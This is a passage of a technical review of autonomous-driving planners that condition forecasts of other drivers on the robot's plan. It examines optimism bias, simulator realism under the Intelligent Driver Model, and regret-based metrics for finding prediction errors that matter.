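Having some forecast mattered a lot for most planners, but making it perfect hardly helped and often made them perform worse. In one scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when it was given the pedestrian's exact future path, although it had avoided the same pedestrian with its own inaccurate forecast.

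Optimistic forecasts could still be harmful despite these results. On interPlan, perfect forecasts significantly improved DTPP's scores for collisions and time to collision, though its total score fell by 12 points. This is roughly what would happen if DTPP's own forecasts had been too favorable and the true ones made it more careful. Random errors in the original forecasts could also produce this pattern, and Distelzweig and colleagues did not report whether the errors tended to favor the robot.

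The total may also have fallen because DTPP uses perfect forecasts badly. Its cost function learned to rank plans using forecasts from one particular predictor, and perfect forecasts are unlike anything it saw in training. This test also may not represent DTPP well, since the planner scored 68.2 here on the standard scenarios, while Yu and colleagues list it at 85.9 on the same benchmark. A better-tuned version might respond differently.

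Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that planners need better candidate plans more than better forecasts. PDM-Closed's candidates all follow its current lane. When the researchers added candidates that move into neighboring lanes, for a total of 60, the interPlan score rose from 41.9 to 63.7. Sixty candidates that all stayed in the lane scored only 43.0. PDM-Closed's trouble with dense traffic therefore looks like the frozen robot problem but is partly due to its limited set of candidates. None of them changed lanes, so the planner could not do so even when other drivers were willing to let it in.

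The same point helps to interpret INTERACT's results. Distelzweig and colleagues compared INTERACT with many planners, including BIBeR-CV and TerraZero. BIBeR-CV uses constant-velocity forecasts to filter out candidates before it uses learned reactive forecasts. TerraZero learns to drive by playing against copies of itself and makes no explicit forecasts. A dash means no score was available.

| Planner | Standard | Hard | interPlan | Lane changes |
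|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.9 | 61.6 |
| BIBeR-CV | 92.8 | 83.0 | 60.1 | 84.5 |
| INTERACT | 93.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 89.1 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | – | 70.9 | – |

INTERACT beat PDM-Closed by 27.5 points on the lane changes, but little of this came from plan-conditioned prediction. A version of INTERACT with constant-velocity forecasts still scored 85.3 there, so about 24 of the 27.5 points came from its candidates, its search and its scoring. The comparison on the hard scenarios is also unfair to PDM-Closed, because the benchmark's designers picked the scenarios where PDM-Closed did worst.

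This background helps explain the earlier remark that the strongest nuPlan planners that reason about other road users had relied on constant-velocity forecasts. PDM-Closed did very well on the standard scenarios, where following the lane is usually enough. By 2026, a few planners with learned reactive forecasts had scored slightly higher on those scenarios, including HYPE, with 92.6 compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed.

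### Collisions without a future leak

Mustafa and colleagues warn that plan-conditioned planners may become too aggressive because they treat the robot as a leader to whom everyone else adapts. Their predictor is also SMART, which is autoregressive, so the end of a plan can't influence the beginning of a forecast. If the future leak were the only source of optimism, their plan-conditioned planners should not have been optimistic.

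Their remedy is to sample several reactions to each plan instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose 70 percent of drivers would yield to a certain merge. A planner that uses only the most likely reaction will assume the driver yields and estimate almost no risk. If it samples ten reactions instead, the driver will refuse to yield in about three of them, and the planner will estimate a substantial chance of a collision.

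To estimate that chance, the planner places a bell-shaped spread around each sampled position and calculates how much of it overlaps with the robot. It weights each sample by the probability that the model assigned to it, then combines the risks from different vehicles:

P(any collision) = 1 − ∏ₐ (1 − Pₐ)

where Pₐ is the chance of hitting vehicle a. With chances of 5 and 10 percent for two vehicles, the total is 14.5 percent. The planner penalizes this total, as described earlier.

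The weighting may itself make the estimate too favorable. The samples already reflect the probabilities, because likely reactions come up more often. Weighting them by probability again counts it twice. In the simplest version of the example, with seven samples that yield and three that don't, the refusals would get a total weight of

(3 × 0.3) / (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.16

instead of 0.30. At each step, the planner also samples only from a limited number of the most likely movements, which could exclude a rare refusal altogether. Both shortcuts favor whatever reaction is most common. When most drivers yield, they lower the estimated risk of pushing in.

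The simulations compare five ways of using the same predictor in the same planner. In one, the forecast depends only on the plan the robot chose at its previous step. Another uses several possible reactions but keeps their probabilities fixed throughout the forecast, so the planner can't benefit from a move that would reveal what the other driver intends. Each entry is a number of runs out of 20, calculated from the published percentages.

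| Forecasts used by the planner | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditioned on the previous plan | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Most likely reaction to each plan | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Several reactions, fixed probabilities | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Full method | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a third scenario, a merge into a neighboring lane, the full method succeeded in 75 percent of runs and the unconditioned planner in 37.5 percent. The other methods had success rates in between. The 37.5 percent figure can't be exact for the 20 runs that Mustafa and colleagues report, since it would mean 7.5 successful runs.

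The on-ramp results suggest that optimism can persist without a leak of future information, but they rest on few collisions. The full method and the version with fixed probabilities had three collisions between them, all with the fixed-probability version. If the two were equally dangerous, that would happen about 12 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for the version that uses the most likely reaction is 5 percent.

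The experiment doesn't isolate the cause either. Since all five planners share a predictor, the differences between them must come from how they use it. The version that considers one reaction ignores the drivers who refuse, which alone could explain its collisions but can't explain those of the version that considers several.

The predictor may also have overestimated how often people yield. For example, it may have learned from recordings in which something unrecorded, such as a wave, led one driver to go and the other to yield. It could also be a poor match for the simulated traffic in the test. The simulated drivers follow a rule called MR-IDM, and the researchers chose how cooperative to make them. If they made them less cooperative than real drivers, a predictor that was correct about real drivers would look optimistic.

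To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same plan many times and compare the predicted chance of yielding with how often drivers yielded. They could then repeat the comparison with a predictor that has a future leak, or with drivers whose behavior matches the training data. Mustafa and colleagues plot how the predicted chance changes during individual encounters but do not make this comparison.

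Those plots do show the predictor correcting itself. When an uncooperative driver keeps coming, the probability of yielding falls quickly and the estimated risk rises, so the planner backs off. When the robot edges forward assertively, the probability of yielding rises and the estimated risk falls. Mustafa and colleagues regard this as useful probing, which is correct if the driver really responds to the robot. But if there is a hidden common cause, the self-delusion described earlier would also lower the estimated risk, even though the driver had not changed.

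### Simulated drivers who always brake

Most of these tests depend on the Intelligent Driver Model, nuPlan's car-following rule. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, it allows only limited interaction with the robot. The standard formula for a driver's acceleration is

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is their preferred speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is how fast the gap is closing. The desired gap s* depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time margin T, and the driver's comfortable acceleration a and deceleration b.

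Suppose a car is traveling at its preferred speed of 10 meters per second when the robot cuts in 12 meters ahead at 8 meters per second. With a = 1, b = 2, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5, the desired gap is 24 meters, twice the actual gap. The simulated driver immediately brakes at 4 meters per second squared. If the robot cuts in only 8 meters ahead, the driver brakes at 9, which is about as hard as a car can brake on dry pavement.

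This simulated driver never looks away, reacts instantly and never retaliates against the robot. A planner that expects everyone to yield will usually be right in this test, so its score may not suffer when it drives aggressively. It can still lose points if the cars get too close, but no driver will speed up to close the gap. INTERACT made its extra progress on the lane changes in traffic of this kind, and less cooperative drivers might have let the robot in less often.

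The rule can also make simulated drivers less cooperative than real people. It responds only to what is ahead in the lane, so a simulated driver does not make room for a robot that is still alongside with its turn signal on. A planner that correctly expects people to open a gap in advance would not get that gap in the simulation.

Scores reported by Yu and colleagues give some evidence of how unnatural this traffic is. The recorded human driver's own path scores 93.7 when the other vehicles replay the recording, but only 81.2 when those vehicles follow the rule. The score drops because the simulated vehicles move differently from the real ones, and a fixed path can't adapt to them.

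Fixed recordings lead to different errors. Suppose a driver in a recording slowed down after two seconds to let someone merge at three. A robot that merges after one second will collide with that driver in the replay, although a real person might have braked. A robot that merges at three seconds will have a gap, even if it did nothing that would lead a real driver to open one. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that a robot trained this way can learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to appear, instead of negotiating for space.

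In replay, recorded drivers move as they did in the log whatever the robot does, so a robot that relies on a driver yielding does well if that driver yielded in the log and badly if they didn't. nuPlan replays pedestrians even in its reactive tests, so a robot that expects a pedestrian to step aside may fail in the same simulation where it can push in front of cars.

One alternative is traffic that learns from recordings how to react. Yadav and Meisen trained a driving network among simulated vehicles that respond to the robot while heading for the places they reached in the recordings. Compared with training on fixed recordings alone, this reduced collisions by up to 27 percent on the nuScenes dataset and up to 79.5 percent at dense intersections in another dataset. Mixing vehicles that react with vehicles that replay their recorded paths worked best.

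They still tested the network with replayed traffic. They argue that if both the robot and the surrounding vehicles were learned models, a good score might reflect the quality of either. Replaying traffic makes the test reproducible, but it can't show whether the robot was right to expect people to make room. Each of their simulated vehicles also has only one predicted future, so a robot can't encounter the same driver yielding on one occasion and refusing on another.

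Simulated traffic learned from recordings can also inherit errors from them, as in the example of the wave. A predictor trained on the same recordings would then appear well calibrated, because it would be wrong about people in the same way as the simulation.

Driving networks can score well in closed-loop tests and still have other weaknesses. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well the internal activity of driving networks encodes where other vehicles are about to go. In near collisions, networks with good overall scores often encoded the critical vehicle's future position too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. These networks mostly choose actions directly and don't compare forecasts for different plans, so the findings are more relevant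 to closed-loop testing than to optimism.

### Errors that changed what the robot did

Average prediction error is a poor way to find the mistakes that matter, because most mistakes don't affect the robot. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* proposes looking for regret instead. After an encounter, when people's movements H are known, the regret of the robot's plan R is

max over R′ of u(R′, H) − u(R, H)

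which is how much better the best available plan would have done. A wrong forecast about a distant car causes no regret if the robot would have driven the same way regardless.

The paper argues that differences in value aren't comparable between situations. In one of its examples, the robot wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would pull away, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved sharply at an intersection to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, so the swerve looked slightly worse. The researchers therefore turn values into probabilities,

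P(R | H) = exp(u(R, H)) / Σ exp(u(R′, H))

and define regret as the probability of the best plan minus that of the chosen one. This gives 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve. The new ranking seems more sensible, but perhaps partly by luck. A gap of 11 makes the chosen plan about 100,000 times less probable than the best one, so the regret is practically equal to the best plan's probability. That probability is lower when several other plans are nearly as good. The measure therefore ranks the collision higher because the robot had fewer good alternatives, and not because colliding is worse than swerving.

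The researchers tested the metric with a plan-conditioned predictor on 96 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from BITS, a simulator whose vehicles learned to drive from recordings. Only 35 percent of the 20 scenes with the highest regret were also among the 20 with the largest prediction errors. In one scene with a large error but little regret, the robot kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. The metric also worked for a small wheeled robot near a pedestrian. Regret was 0.31 when a wrong forecast brought the two unexpectedly close, but 0.05 when one made no difference.

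They then retrained part of the predictor on different sets of scenes. The table shows the average collision cost afterwards in three high-regret scenes not used for training.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 1.2 |

Training on high-regret scenes reduced the cost by 65 percent and was clearly more useful than training on the same number of random ones. Using all the data worked better still. The researchers repeated the training three times, but three scenes are very few.

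Regret has a more basic problem as a test for optimism, because it compares plans against the movements people actually made, as if they would have moved the same way whatever the robot did. Suppose that 90 percent of drivers would yield if the robot pushed in, but none would slow down otherwise. Pushing in is worth 10 if the driver yields and −20 if not, and waiting is worth 0.

If the robot pushes in and the driver yields, its regret is zero. If the driver refuses, waiting would have been better by 20. The average regret for pushing in is therefore 2. If the robot waits, the driver keeps going, and given that recorded movement, pushing in would have caused a collision. Waiting therefore always has zero regret, although pushing in is worth 7 on average. A designer choosing between two planners by regret alone would prefer the one that never merges.

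Regret in a single encounter also cannot distinguish optimism from accepted risk. If the driver refuses to yield, a planner that correctly predicted a 90 percent chance of yielding has a regret of 20, and so does an overconfident planner that predicted 100 percent. If the driver yields, both have a regret of zero.

For comparison, the researchers also tried an older metric that comes closer to measuring optimism. It flags a scene when the robot's actual reward falls near the bottom of the range the planner predicted. It flagged all 96 scenes, which the researchers saw as a weakness because a metric that flags everything can't pick out the worst cases. They suspect this happened because the simulated vehicles drove too differently from those in the predictor's training data.

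This result is striking for the question of optimism, however, because it suggests that the planner regularly did worse than predicted. It doesn't show that the predictions overestimated how many people would yield. The predictor could have been wrong about vehicles that never interacted with the robot, and if one bad moment is enough to flag a 20-second scene, some flags would have occurred by chance. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the average predicted reward with the average actual reward, separately for the plans that needed someone to make room.
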